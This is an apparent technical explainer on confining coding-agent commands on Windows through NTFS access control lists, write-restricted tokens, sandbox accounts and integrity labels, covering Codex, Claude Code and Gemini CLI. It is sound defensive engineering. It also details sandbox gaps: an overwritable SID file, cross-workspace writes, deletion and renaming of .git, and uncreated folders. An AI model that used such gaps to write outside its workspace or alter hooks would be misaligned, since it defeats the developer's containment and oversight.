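# Confining coding-agent writes through NTFS access control lists on Windows

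## How Windows decides whether a program may write to a file

A coding agent is a program that sends a developer's request to a language model and then runs, on the developer's machine, the commands the model returns. Most of these are commands the developer would type anyway, such as listing a folder, creating a Git branch, running Python tests or building the project. By default they run with all of the developer's rights, so a mistaken or malicious command can also delete a photo collection or change another program's settings. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on these commands and on every process they start. Makers of agents usually want commands to write only in the workspace, which is the project folder the agent works in, and in any other folder the user adds (a writable root).

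On macOS and Linux, a tool can give that rule to the operating system when it starts a command. On Windows, the tool usually gives the agent's commands their own identity, then edits the permissions on the files themselves so that this identity may write in the workspace. Those permissions are the access control lists of NTFS, the standard Windows file system. These extra steps are needed because of how Windows reads the lists.

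### What the sandbox has to allow

David Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (OpenAI, May 2026) that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had no sandbox on Windows when he joined its team in September 2025. Users could approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, but this took up time the agent should have saved. They could also turn on Full Access mode, which let every command run without oversight.

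The default that OpenAI wanted lies between the two: Codex may read files almost anywhere, write within the workspace, and use the internet only if the user allows it. Every process in the tree has to inherit these limits. A single command to install a package may start a shell, which starts a script, which starts a compiler, so limiting only the shell would achieve little. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's later account, again puts the file and network limits under the user's control. Bolin notes that running commands on the user's machine is among the things Codex does most often, and he treats the sandbox as one layer of defence on top of the model's training.

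Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox with much the same defaults, but the user has to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands may write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, and may read most of the machine. The sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the Linux environment that runs inside Windows, but Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows itself.

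### Identities on one side, permissions on the other

Windows decides about access by comparing two things, one attached to the process and one attached to the file.

Each process has an access token that identifies who it is acting for. The token does this with security identifiers (SIDs), the values Windows uses to name users, groups and other identities. For example, S-1-5-32-544 is the SID of the local administrators group. A token holds the SIDs of the user and the user's groups, along with a logon SID that identifies the current login session. It also lists the user's privileges, such as the right to take ownership of files. A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's token, so the programs a user starts after logging in, and any programs those start in turn, carry the same SIDs.

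The file has a security descriptor, which contains the owner's SID and an access control list (ACL). Windows also has a separate list for auditing, but ACL here means the discretionary list that controls access, called the DACL in Microsoft's documentation. Each item in the list is an access control entry (ACE). The relevant parts of an ordinary ACE are whether it allows or denies access, the one SID it applies to, and the rights it covers.

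Windows stores the rights as bits in a number called the access mask. The bit for writing data has the value 2. According to Microsoft's *file access rights constants*, it grants the right to change a file's contents or, on a folder, to create files there. Changing a file's attributes (value 256) and deleting it are separate rights. "May write" therefore covers several rights, and a tool must grant all of them for an agent to work normally in a folder. Codex grants write, execute and delete.

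### The access check, step by step

To use a file, a program first opens it and specifies the rights it requests. Windows checks the request at that point, as Microsoft's *Access Rights* explains, and later writes go through the handle that the program received. The outline of the check below leaves out some special cases from the pseudocode in Microsoft's *2.5.3.2 Access Check Algorithm Pseudocode*, such as the lists of object types that Active Directory uses.

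1. If the file has no ACL at all, Windows grants everything. This differs from an ACL with no entries, which lets nobody in except the owner, and the owner only in the limited way of step 2.
2. If the token contains the owner's SID, Windows grants the right to read the ACL and the right to change it, unless the ACL has an entry that governs the owner's own rights.
3. Windows goes through the entries from top to bottom, with a note of the rights that the program has asked for and not yet received. It skips any entry whose SID is not in the token.
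4. An allow entry strikes its rights off the note. A deny entry that covers any right still on the note ends the check, and Windows refuses the whole request.
5. If the note is empty, Windows grants the request. If the entries run out first, it refuses.

For example, the file `C:\proj\notes.txt` has three entries. The first denies write to the group Contractors, the second allows read to the group Users, and the third allows read and write to the group Developers. Dana's token holds her own SID and two groups, Users and Developers. Her editor opens the file for reading and writing, whose bits have the values 1 and 2, so the note of requested rights starts at 3.

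| Entry | In Dana's token? | Still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deny write to Contractors | No, skip | Read and write (3) |
| Allow read to Users | Yes | Write (2) |
| Allow read and write to Developers | Yes | Nothing (0), so Windows grants the request |

No single entry had to give Dana everything. Rights accumulate across her groups, and none of the entries mentions Dana herself.

Ben has the same two groups and is also a contractor. For him the first entry applies, write is still on the note, and Windows refuses without looking at the other two. He doesn't get read access as a consolation either, because the answer covers the request as a whole. A program that asks only to read would succeed. (For this reason Microsoft advises programs to ask for the least they need. There is a mode in which a program asks for whatever it can get, and Microsoft advises against that one.)

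Eve belongs to Users only. The second entry gives her read access, the third does not apply to her, and the list ends without granting her write access. Windows therefore refuses her too, although no entry denies her anything. Microsoft's *DACLs and ACEs* states the general rule that anyone the entries leave out has no access. Sandbox designers rely heavily on this rule. An identity that appears on no file's list cannot write anywhere, and designers can then grant it write access to one folder.

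### Why the order of entries matters

A deny entry blocks only rights that earlier entries have not already granted. If the deny entry in the example came last instead of first, the entries for Users and Developers would together grant Ben's program every right it requested. Windows would then allow the request, and the deny entry would have no effect.

The order of entries in an access control list can change what a user may do with a file. Raymond Chen gives an example in Microsoft's *Why does canonical order for ACEs put deny ACEs ahead of allow* (2007). His list grants write to Alice, then denies read and write to Users, then grants read to Users. Alice, who is a member of Users, can write to the file but cannot read it. The standard order puts deny entries first to prevent such results, and Chen argues that the reverse order would make deny entries useless. Swapping two neighbouring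 allow entries changes nothing, and neither does swapping two neighbouring deny entries, so the only real choice is which kind comes first. If allow entries came first, a deny entry could refuse only access that the check would refuse anyway. With deny entries first, an administrator can grant access to a group and deny it to one of its members.

Files also receive entries from the folders above them, by inheritance, and this complicates the order. Microsoft's *Order of ACEs in a DACL* sets it out:

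- Explicit entries, those that someone set on the file itself, come before all inherited ones.
- Among the explicit entries, deny comes before allow.
- Inherited entries follow by distance: those from the parent folder, then those from the grandparent, and so on up.
- Within each of these levels, deny again comes before allow.

An allow entry set directly on a file can therefore override a deny entry inherited from its folder. Suppose `C:\proj` passes down an entry that denies write access to Contractors, a group that includes Ben, but someone has set an entry on `notes.txt` in that folder that allows Ben to write. Windows checks the explicit entry first, so Ben can write to the file. A sandbox that protects a folder with an inherited deny entry thus also depends on the access control lists of the files and subfolders inside it.

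Windows does not always put the entries in order. Some of the functions that add an entry append it to the end of the list, and Microsoft leaves the sorting to the calling program. A program that doesn't sort them can leave a deny entry below an allow entry for the same SID, so that the deny entry gives no protection. The user may not notice, because graphical permission editors typically don't show the order, as Chen points out.

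### Why no entry can single out the agent

Suppose Dana wants her agent's copy of Python to write under `C:\proj` and nowhere else. The Windows access check can't enforce that rule because it doesn't consider which program is asking. Microsoft's *2.1.4.14 AccessCheck*, which describes the file-system version of the algorithm, gives its inputs as the user's security context, the file's security descriptor, and the requested access rights. They don't include the program's name or a list of folders for the process. Windows uses the path to find the file, then checks only that file's own access control list.

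Dana could try to get the effect with ordinary entries.

She could add an entry to `C:\proj` that allows her account to write there, but her account already can, and the entry wouldn't remove the account's write access anywhere else.

She could add entries that deny her account write access everywhere else. Python could then no longer write to her documents, but neither could her word processor. Both programs run with tokens that hold the same SIDs, so Windows gives them the same access to every file.

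Even this drastic version would do little against a command meant to bypass it, though it would stop accidental writes. Dana owns most of the files in her profile, and by step 2 of the check an owner may usually change the ACL. A command running under her ordinary token could therefore remove the deny entry and then write to the file.

This check suits a machine that several people share, where it keeps Dana and Ben out of each other's files. A coding agent poses a different problem, because Dana wants to restrain a program that runs under her own account.

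If a file's access control list can only name identities, the agent's commands need an identity that Dana's other programs lack. A tool can run the commands under a separate Windows account, or under Dana's account with a write-restricted token, which requires every write to pass a second check against a short list of SIDs. Either way, the tool must then add an entry for the new identity to the access control lists of the real files in the workspace, so the rule "write only here" is stored as many separate permissions on the developer's disk.

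### How macOS and Linux attach the rule to the process

With Seatbelt, the sandbox built into Apple's macOS, a tool can state the rule much as Dana would. The tool writes a short text profile that forbids writing except below a given path, then starts the command under that profile. The profile also applies to every process the command starts, but not to Dana's editor, which runs at the same time under the same account.

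On Linux, Codex and several other tools use bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own view of the file system. In that view, the whole disk can appear read-only, with the project folder mounted on top as writable. If the command tries to write to Dana's documents, it gets the same error as if they were on a read-only disc. Programs outside the sandbox keep the normal view.

In both cases the files are unchanged, so they need no preparation before the command starts, and the rule ends when the command's last process exits. Two agents can run on one machine at the same time under different rules without leaving anything behind in each other's folders. An ACL entry, however, stays on the file until someone removes it, even when no agent is running, and every program that reads or copies permissions will encounter it.

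Wiesen lists three drawbacks of this approach for Codex. Applying the entries can take a long time, depending on how the workspace is laid out. The entries also change the developer's system, though he considers this a mild effect because they name a SID that only the sandbox uses. Finally, the policy is hard to change. On macOS Codex generates a different profile, while on Windows the same change may require a slow pass over the files. He gives no timings, so it is unclear how long the delays are in practice. ACLs are not necessarily the less strict method, since the operating system enforces all of these rules whether or not a command cooperates.

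### The ready-made options that OpenAI turned down

OpenAI considered the sandboxes that come with Windows before building its own. AppContainer, an application sandbox, gives each application little access by default. Wiesen rejected it because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the model calls. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, was unsuitable because Codex has to work on the user's actual files and tools, and because the Home editions of Windows don't include it. He also rejected integrity labels, the trust levels that Windows can assign to files, because they would have opened the workspace to programs other than Codex.

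Wiesen calls AppContainer strong isolation and Windows Sandbox much stronger, but neither could support a developer's everyday work without a good deal of extra machinery. OpenAI's older documentation page, *Sandboxing*, can confuse readers because it describes an experimental Windows sandbox whose restricted token derives from an AppContainer profile. It also recommends WSL or a Docker container for secure isolation. Wiesen's later account describes a design without AppContainer.

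Newer versions of Windows have begun to offer path rules closer to those of macOS and Linux, but most of the tools below were designed around the features Windows already had.

- Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which runs in the terminal, in code editors and as a desktop application. Its Windows sandbox is the best documented of the group.
- sandbox-runtime is the open-source package from Anthropic on which Claude Code builds its sandbox.
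- Gemini CLI is Google's open-source coding agent for the terminal.
- Antigravity is Google's development environment, built around agents that edit and run code.
- Sandy is a smaller tool for running programs in a sandbox on Windows.
- MXC is Microsoft's own project, which Microsoft describes as "policy-driven, layered isolation and containment". Other companies already build on it: Unsloth, whose software runs language models locally, uses MXC for tool calls on Windows and measures 164 milliseconds per call, against 110 with Seatbelt and 50 with bubblewrap.

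## Which identity receives the write permission

Toolmakers have used or considered four ways to let an agent's commands write to the workspace. They can add a permission entry for a synthetic SID, a separate Windows account or the package SID of an AppContainer, or they can give the files a low integrity label. These options differ in who else can write to the workspace afterward, with a synthetic SID being the narrowest choice and a low integrity label by far the widest.

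### A synthetic SID and a token with two checks

A synthetic SID belongs to no account, so no ordinary token contains it. Codex creates one at setup and adds an entry for it to the workspace's access control list. To use that entry, Codex starts the agent's commands with a write-restricted token.

In the "unelevated" mode, which needs no administrator's approval, this token is a restricted copy of the developer's own. For Dana, the developer of the earlier examples, it still holds her user SID and her groups, and it also has a short list of restricted SIDs. When a command asks to write to a file, Windows reads the file's ACL twice:

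1. In the account check, it compares the entries with Dana's SID and her groups, as it would for any of her programs.
2. In the restricted check, it compares the same entries with the restricted SIDs only.

Windows allows the write only if both checks succeed. For a read, it runs only the account check, so the command can read whatever Dana can.

Wiesen names three SIDs in the restricted list: Everyone, the current logon session, and the synthetic SID, which he calls `sandbox-write`. If Dana has no administrator's rights, there are four possible outcomes:

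| File | Account check | Restricted check | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C:\proj\notes.txt`, with an entry for the synthetic SID | Pass | Pass | Allowed |
| A letter in Dana's documents, with no such entry | Pass | Fail | Refused |
| A file in `C:\proj` that an administrator lets Dana only read | Fail | Pass | Refused |
| A system file in `C:\Windows` | Fail | Fail | Refused |

The sandbox exists for cases like the letter, which Dana's editor can change and the agent's commands can't. On the file that Dana may only read, Windows refuses the write even though the synthetic SID has a write entry there. Microsoft's Vista-era post *Write-restricted token* explains that restricted SIDs can only take away access that the account already has, so the entry on the workspace gives nobody new access. Dana's other programs have no restricted list and don't need the entry. If one of them made itself a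 token with the synthetic SID in the list, it would only lose access.

A sandboxed command also can't escape by creating a less restricted token for itself. When a program restricts a token that already has a list of restricting SIDs, Windows keeps only the SIDs that appear in both the old list and the new one, so the command can't add any.

The list includes Everyone and the logon session because programs also write to things other than files, such as the desktop they run on, whose permissions often grant access to one of the two. The drawback is that a command can also write to any folder where both Dana and Everyone have write permission.

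Windows Vista used this arrangement before OpenAI did. It ran its firewall service under a write-restricted token with a SID for that service, the logon SID, Everyone, and a SID that stands for all write-restricted services. Microsoft gave the service's SID full control of the firewall log folder and one part of the registry (the database of Windows settings). Otherwise, the service could write only to places open to Everyone. The drawback, according to the post, is that a developer has to find every write the program needs and grant each one. This is manageable for a service with one log folder. The writes a coding agent needs are harder to list, but most of them fall inside one folder.

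Commands often send unwanted output to NUL, the Windows device that discards whatever a program writes to it, and Windows treats this as a write like any other. *Windows Sandbox*, the first version of the Codex sandbox code (October 2025), therefore contains a function that adds an entry for the synthetic SID to the device's permissions.

Codex also has to store the SID, in a file called `cap_sid`, because no account database holds it. In November 2025 this file held two synthetic SIDs, one for commands that may write in the workspace and one for read-only commands. The file was originally in the workspace's `.codex` folder, where sandboxed commands could overwrite it, as the developer iceweasel-oai points out in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex repository. A command could presumably have replaced the synthetic SID with that of a group that has write access elsewhere, and the next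 token would have included that group in its list. OpenAI moved the file to the `.codex` folder in the user's profile, outside the workspace.

### Which rights count as writes

The restricted check applies only to writes, so its scope depends on which access rights Windows counts as write access. According to Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)*, the reference page for the function that makes these tokens, Windows considers their restricted SIDs "only when evaluating write access", but the page doesn't list the rights this covers.

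The restricted check clearly covers writing data. It is less certain whether it covers deleting a file or changing its ACL, and both matter in the unelevated mode. Dana owns her letter, so she has the right to change its ACL. If the restricted check didn't cover that right, a command could add an entry for the synthetic SID and then overwrite the letter.

In the October 2025 code, *Windows Sandbox* grants the synthetic SID the standard Windows sets of read, write and execute rights, none of which includes the right to delete. Yet its test script includes commands that should succeed in deleting, renaming and moving files in the workspace, and a comment marks the deletion as an expected success "on this host". This suggests that Windows didn't apply the restricted check to deletion on the developer's machine. The script doesn't test whether commands can delete files outside the workspace,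 where such a gap would do real damage.

OpenAI's older page *Sandboxing*, however, implies that the sandbox prevents deletion except in folders where Everyone may write, since it lists deletion among the things the sandbox can't prevent there. Codex now grants the right to delete explicitly, so work inside the workspace is unaffected either way. Anyone who builds a sandbox on a write-restricted token alone should test deletion and ACL changes outside the workspace before relying on it.

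### Why OpenAI moved to separate accounts

OpenAI's reason for giving the commands their own Windows accounts had to do with the network rather than with files.

The unelevated mode only weakly restricts a command's internet access. Codex sets environment variables that direct traffic to a proxy address where nothing answers, makes Git's SSH command fail immediately, and places dummy versions of SSH and SCP where the shell finds them first. This stops many ordinary tools, but a program can still get through if it ignores the variables and opens its own connection, as many harmless programs do. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and didn't expect it to stop hostile code.

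Windows Firewall could enforce the rule, but Wiesen found no way to aim it at the agent's commands:

- A firewall rule can't match a SID in a token's restricted list, so the synthetic SID is no use here.
- A rule for `codex.exe` doesn't cover the Git and Python processes that Codex starts, while a rule for `python.exe` also cuts off every other Python program on the machine.
- A rule for Dana's account blocks everything she runs.
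- A rule for a port or an address blocks one kind of traffic, and OpenAI wanted to block all outbound traffic from one tree of processes.

The commands therefore needed to run under a separate user account. In "elevated" mode, Codex creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and adds firewall rules that block all outbound traffic from the offline one, so a command's internet access depends on the account it runs under. A separate program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, creates the accounts and firewall rules, which requires the administrator approval OpenAI had hoped to avoid. The program also encrypts the accounts' credentials and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them.

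Starting a command under another account turned out to be awkward. Codex itself runs as Dana. It could log the sandbox account in and make a restricted token for it, but Windows didn't reliably let it start a process with that token. OpenAI split the job in two:

1. Codex starts a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, as the sandbox account and without restrictions.
2. The runner makes a restricted copy of its own token and starts the agent's command with it.

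Microsoft's reference page explains why this probably works. A program normally needs a special privilege to start a process with a different token, but not if that token is a restricted version of its own.

OpenAI's *Windows*, the current documentation, recommends the elevated mode and treats the unelevated one as a fallback. Codex falls back when it can't complete the setup, for instance because the user declines the administrator prompt or because company policy forbids new local accounts or firewall changes. On some managed machines the setup succeeds and commands still fail with error 1385, which means that Windows won't let the new accounts log on in the way Codex needs. (Codex also accepts a newer setting, `mxc`, according to Navigara, an index of its code changes; that hands the choice of mechanism to Microsoft's MXC.)

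Both modes run commands on a private desktop by default, which blocks one way to bypass file permissions. On a shared desktop, a restricted program can send window messages to an unrestricted one to make it act on the restricted program's behalf. Microsoft therefore warns against running restricted programs on the default desktop.

### What the workspace needs when the account changes

The elevated mode keeps the write-restricted token, with Everyone, a logon SID and the synthetic SID in its list. But the account check now applies to CodexSandboxOffline instead of Dana, and her project folder has probably never had an entry for that account.

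Suppose the folder `C:\Users\Dana\shop` allows full access to Dana, administrators and the operating system, and Codex has added an entry for the synthetic SID. A command running as CodexSandboxOffline tries to save a file there. The command passes the restricted check because the synthetic SID has an entry, but it fails the account check because no entry names the sandbox account or any of its groups. The synthetic SID doesn't help with the account check because it appears only in the restricted list, which Windows ignores during that check.

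Microsoft's services don't have this problem. Windows puts a service's SID both among the token's groups and in its restricted list, so one entry satisfies both checks. The function that Codex uses can't do the same: it can disable SIDs, remove privileges and set restricted SIDs, but it can't add a group. The workspace therefore needs write permission for the sandbox accounts, or for a group that contains them, as well as for the synthetic SID. A change of December 2025 in *Commit graph*, the history of a copy of the Codex repository, fits this: the elevated setup applies both read and write permissions to the workspace's top folders, and it finishes doing so before it continues. (Elsewhere on the disk, the accounts also need read permissions that Dana's own account had from the start.)

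An entry for an account does give someone new access. CodexSandboxOffline had no rights in Dana's folder, and now every program that runs under that account passes the account check there. The account gains write access to each project Dana opens with Codex. Normally only Codex starts programs under its sandbox accounts, and every program except the runner gets a restricted token. But a program that logged on with the account's password would have no restricted list and could write in all of these projects, which is one reason to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

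The separate account better protects files outside the workspace. It owns none of Dana's files and ordinarily has no right to change or delete them. If a command tries to delete her letter or rewrite its ACL, Windows denies the request at the account check, regardless of what the restricted check covers. OpenAI adopted separate accounts for the firewall, but they also remove most of the doubt about what counts as a write.

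Anthropic's sandbox-runtime also uses an account, named `srt-sandbox`. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an outside audit of version 0.0.65, describes an early Windows version that combines a dedicated local account, entries in the files' ACLs and a restricted token. This version blocks network traffic through the Windows Filtering Platform, the system layer on which Windows Firewall runs. It also places the processes in a job object, which lets a program manage them as one unit.

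Two companies arrived at nearly the same combination, which suggests that Windows offers few other ways to control both file and network access for arbitrary commands. The two products are at different stages, though. Grida labels the Windows part of sandbox-runtime an alpha, not equivalent to the macOS and Linux parts, and advises developers to disable features that need a sandbox until they have built and tested the missing pieces themselves.

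### The package SID of an AppContainer

Windows gives every AppContainer its own package SID. A tool can run the agent's commands in an AppContainer and add an entry for its package SID to the workspace's access control list. Only processes in that container can use the entry, so it is about as narrow as an entry for a synthetic SID.

A write-restricted token doesn't restrict reading, but with an AppContainer the tool must also grant read access to every program outside the workspace that the commands use. OpenAI couldn't list those programs in advance. An AppContainer may well suit a tool that runs programs with more predictable needs. Sandy offers both kinds of sandbox, and its *Internals & Access Control* describes how it edits folder permissions for each. Grida suggests an AppContainer with job objects as a substitute for the Windows part of sandbox-runtime.

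The code of October 2025 suggests that Codex uses a restricted token, not one tied to an AppContainer profile as OpenAI's older page *Sandboxing* states. *Windows Sandbox* names its sandbox type `WindowsRestrictedToken`. Its settings list the parts of the Windows API that the sandbox uses, and the list omits the part with the functions for creating AppContainer profiles. *Windows Sandbox Security Details*, OpenAI's notes in the repository, also describes a restricted token and a list of writable folders.

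The older page is almost certainly wrong on this point. The mistake may come from the term "capability SID". AppContainers use capability SIDs to represent permissions such as internet access, and the Codex code also calls its synthetic SID a capability SID.

### A low integrity label

Gemini CLI takes a different route on Windows. It leaves the entries for users and groups alone and changes the file's integrity label.

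Windows has five integrity levels: untrusted, low, medium, high and system. Most desktop programs run at medium. According to Chromium's documentation, a process can by default read a file with a higher label than its own but can't write to it. If a tool runs the agent's commands at low integrity, they can't write to Dana's ordinary files, even though they run under her account and the ACLs would allow it. The tool then lowers the label on the workspace so the commands can write there. None of this requires an administrator's approval, and Wiesen found the idea elegant in theory.

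An integrity label specifies a level rather than a program. After Gemini CLI has labelled `C:\proj` low, the integrity rule no longer blocks writes from any low-integrity process, and any such process running under Dana's account also passes the ordinary ACL. Programs run at low integrity because someone distrusts what they handle. Internet Explorer's sandbox, for example, relied on integrity levels to contain the code that handled web pages. A malicious page that took over such a process normally couldn't modify Dana's source code. With the label lowered, it could change a build script, which Dana would later run with her full rights.

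Wiesen rejected labels because, he argues, a low label turns the developer's real project into a "low-integrity sink" for the whole machine, and this change in trust is hard to contain even if the developer's own tools keep working. His objection is sound, because the label fails the test of who else gains access more clearly than any of the alternatives.

The exposure also outlasts the agent's work. Gemini CLI sets the label with `icacls`, a command that comes with Windows, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* warns that the change stays on the disk. Files that the sandbox created or modified remain low after the session ends. To raise the label again, the user runs:

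`icacls "C:\path\to\dir" /setintegritylevel Medium`

Google leaves this step to the user, who first has to know which files and folders the sandbox has labelled. Gemini CLI skips system folders such as `C:\Windows`. It can also ask the user to approve extra permissions for a single run, such as access to another folder. If Gemini CLI makes that folder writable by lowering its label, the label remains after the run, so every low-integrity process under the account can continue to use a permission that seemed temporary.

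### One synthetic SID for each workspace

A synthetic SID keeps other programs out of the workspace, but at first it didn't stop the agent's commands in one project from writing to another. Until February 2026, Codex used one synthetic SID for everything its commands could write to: the workspace, the temporary folders and any additional writable roots.

Suppose Dana uses Codex in `C:\shop` on Monday and in `C:\blog` on Tuesday. The entry on `C:\shop` remains, so both folders now have an entry for the same SID. A command that Codex starts in `C:\blog` has that SID in its restricted list, so it passes the restricted check in `C:\shop` too. It also passes the account check, because Dana's account or the sandbox account can write in both folders. A malicious package in the blog project could therefore change the shop's code, even though Dana opened only the blog that day.

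A separate account doesn't help here, since commands from all workspaces share the same two accounts. Only a different SID in the restricted list can tell the projects apart. On 3 February 2026, iceweasel-oai changed the code so that each workspace has its own synthetic SID. The commit message, in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/windows-sandbox-rs*, a public copy of the sandbox's source folder, explains that temporary folders and additional writable roots keep the old "generic" SID, because they apply to the whole installation. For a command that Codex starts in `C:\blog`, with writing to temporary folders enabled, the result is:

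| Where the command tries to write | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| `C:\blog` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `C:\shop` | Allowed | Refused |
| The user's temporary folder | Allowed | Allowed |
| `D:\cache`, which Dana added as a writable root while working on the shop | Allowed | Allowed |

Windows refuses the command's write to `C:\shop` only if the folder has no entry for the generic SID left over from before the change. The commit message doesn't mention removing such entries.

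Commands from all projects can still write to the temporary folder. If a build in `C:\shop` leaves a script there and runs it later, a command from `C:\blog` can change the script in between. The altered script then runs with the shop's SID and can write in `C:\shop`. The same risk applies to `D:\cache`, so a user who adds a writable root for one project should assume that commands from every other project can write there too.

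Wiesen's May 2026 account describes a single `sandbox-write` SID, but that passage is about the first prototype. The code had switched to separate SIDs three months before his account. The change also let Codex protect the `.codex` folder of the workspace it is running in, another reason given in the commit message.

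## Read-only folders inside a writable workspace

The entry on the workspace lets the agent's commands write to everything in the project folder, including a few subfolders whose contents later run outside the sandbox or configure programs that do. One is `.git`, which holds the project's history and its hooks, scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as before each commit. If a sandboxed command changed the `pre-commit` hook in Dana's project, Git would run the changed script with all of her rights the next time she committed from her own terminal. `.git\config` is also sensitive because it can specify other programs for Git to start.

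The `.codex` folder holds the project's settings for Codex, and `.agents` holds instructions for coding agents. A command that edited them could change how the agent behaves in later sessions. Wiesen lists these three folders as examples of places where Codex denies writes inside a writable workspace.

Other project files carry the same risk. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the documentation for Codex's newer rule system, advises users to treat changes to build steps, package manager hooks and shell startup files as sensitive, because other tools may run them later outside the sandbox. A tool can't make them all read-only, because editing build scripts is part of the agent's job. Users can protect additional folders, as OpenAI's example does for `.devcontainer`.

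Protecting `.git` also blocks Git commands that write to it. `git log` still works, but `git add`, `git commit` and branch creation fail in the sandbox, and the user has to approve running them outside it.

### The deny entry on the subfolder

Codex protects a subfolder with an explicit entry that denies write access to the synthetic SID. In the unelevated mode, the ACL of `C:\proj\.git` then looks roughly like this:

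| Order | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny write to the synthetic SID | Set on `.git` itself |
| 2 | Allow read, write, execute and delete to the synthetic SID | Inherited from `C:\proj` |
| 3 | Allow full control to Dana | Inherited from `C:\proj` |

Suppose a sandboxed command tries to create a file in `.git`. In the account check, Windows skips the first two entries because the synthetic SID is not among Dana's ordinary SIDs, and the third entry grants the request. In the restricted check, Windows reaches the deny entry first and refuses the request. Dana's editor has no restricted list, so it can still write to `.git`.

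The deny entry has to be inheritable, or it would protect the folder but not the files already in it. `.git\hooks\pre-commit` then inherits the deny entry from `.git` and the allow entry from `C:\proj`. Windows checks entries from the nearer folder first, so it refuses writes to the file too.

Deny entries also have to cover every synthetic SID that can write to the folder. Suppose Dana opens `C:\shop` as a workspace and later adds it as a writable root for her blog project. `C:\shop` now has allow entries for two SIDs, the shop's own and the generic one that Codex uses for writable roots. A deny entry for the shop's SID alone wouldn't stop commands from the blog project, because they don't carry that SID.

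According to *Commit graph*, OpenAI's Windows sandbox made `.git` read-only in November 2025 and added separate protections for `.codex` and `.agents` in February 2026. The developer Eric Traut noticed that `.agents` was unprotected on Windows while he was documenting the same protection on macOS and Linux. Since a January change, Codex no longer treats `.codex` as a workspace when it is itself the folder that Codex opens.

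In the newer rule system, users can write their own profiles, which are named sets of file and network rules. OpenAI recommends extending the built-in `:workspace` profile, which keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only. Someone who writes a profile from scratch should check that it also protects those folders.

### Folders that do not exist yet

Windows stores an ACL entry on an existing file or folder, so it cannot store a deny entry for an `.agents` folder that does not exist yet. A Seatbelt rule on macOS applies to a path, so it can cover a folder before anyone creates it.

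A tool also can't use NTFS permissions to block only the creation of a file or folder with a particular name. Microsoft's *Controlling Child Object Creation in C++* explains that NTFS has one right for creating files in a folder and another for creating subfolders. Denying the subfolder right on `C:\proj` would stop the agent from creating any folder at the top of the project.

The tool therefore has to create the folder before denying writes to it. Codex does this for some rules. In March 2026, viyatb-oai (2026), a Codex developer, changed the elevated setup so that if a user's rule marks a missing folder inside a writable one as read-only, the setup creates the folder before adding the deny entry.

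When OpenAI introduced the built-in protection of `.agents`, Codex added the deny entry only if the folder existed. If it didn't, a command could create it, and the new folder would inherit write permission from the workspace. If Codex then added the deny entry at the next setup, it would preserve whatever the command had put there. The March change keeps the old behaviour for existing policies, so this gap probably remained. Dana can avoid it by creating an empty `.agents` folder before she starts Codex. For `.git`, she would do better to run `git init` herself, because an empty read-only `.git` folder would make the agent's own `git init` fail.

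In the elevated mode, the sandbox account owns a folder that a command creates, and an owner can usually change the folder's ACL. If the setup program creates the folder instead, the sandbox account doesn't become its owner.

### When `.git` is a file

In some projects, `.git` is a small text file that contains the path to the real Git folder. Git creates this file in worktrees (additional working copies of a repository) and submodules (repositories inside another repository). For a worktree in `C:\feature`, the file might point to `C:\main\.git\worktrees\feature`.

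A sandbox has to protect both the `.git` file and the folder it points to. A command that could edit the file could point Git to another folder containing hooks the command chose. Codex did not deny writes to `.git` files on Windows until Max Kong fixed this in January 2026.

On macOS, the Seatbelt profile also keeps the target folder read-only, according to *codex-core*, the description of Codex's main code library. Kong's change on Windows applies only to the `.git` file, which is often enough. If Dana opens just `C:\feature`, commands already can't write to the target, because it lies outside the workspace and has no entry for the synthetic SID. A submodule's target normally lies inside the main project's `.git` folder, where the deny entry covers it.

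A workspace that contains several repositories is harder to protect. Suppose Dana opens `C:\work`, with the main repository in `C:\work\main` and a worktree in `C:\work\feature`. The three folders that Wiesen lists sit directly in the directory where Codex runs, but `main` and `feature` each keep their own `.git` one level down. A design that protects only the top level would leave both `.git` entries writable. The tool then has to search subfolders for repositories, or the user has to add a rule for each one.

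### Deleting and renaming

Denying write access to `.git` doesn't by itself stop a command from deleting or renaming the folder. Windows has two separate rights for this:

- DELETE applies to a file or folder and allows a program to delete or rename it.
- FILE_DELETE_CHILD applies to a folder and allows a program to delete or rename the items directly inside it, even if an item's own ACL denies DELETE.

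Either right is enough. Renaming also requires the right to create an item in the destination folder, which the agent has throughout the workspace.

The sandbox has to stop commands from renaming `.git` because Git finds the folder by name. If a command renamed it and created a new `.git`, the new folder would inherit write permission from the workspace and have no deny entry. The original hooks would be intact, but Git would no longer use them.

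The deny entry on `.git` must therefore include DELETE. The allow entry on the workspace must leave out FILE_DELETE_CHILD. It must also leave out the rights to change an ACL and to take ownership, since either right would let a command remove the deny entry. The agent can still delete ordinary files because they inherit DELETE from the workspace.

Windows' standard "Modify" permission has just this combination. The Codex code of December 2025, in a commit titled *use a junction for the cwd while read ACLs are being applied*, grants one right more:

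| Right | Modify | Codex, December 2025 | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, write and execute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DELETE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FILE_DELETE_CHILD | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the ACL, take ownership | No | No | Yes |

If commands have FILE_DELETE_CHILD on the workspace, a deny entry on `.git` can't stop them from renaming it, no matter which rights the entry denies. OpenAI may have granted FILE_DELETE_CHILD so that commands could delete files that hadn't inherited DELETE. Wiesen's May 2026 account mentions only "write, execute, and delete access", so it doesn't show whether Codex still grants FILE_DELETE_CHILD.

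The unelevated mode may have a further problem, because the restricted check may not cover deletion. If it doesn't, only the account check would determine whether the agent can delete a file, and Dana's account normally has full control of her project. The sandbox then couldn't deny the agent the right to delete without also denying it to Dana.

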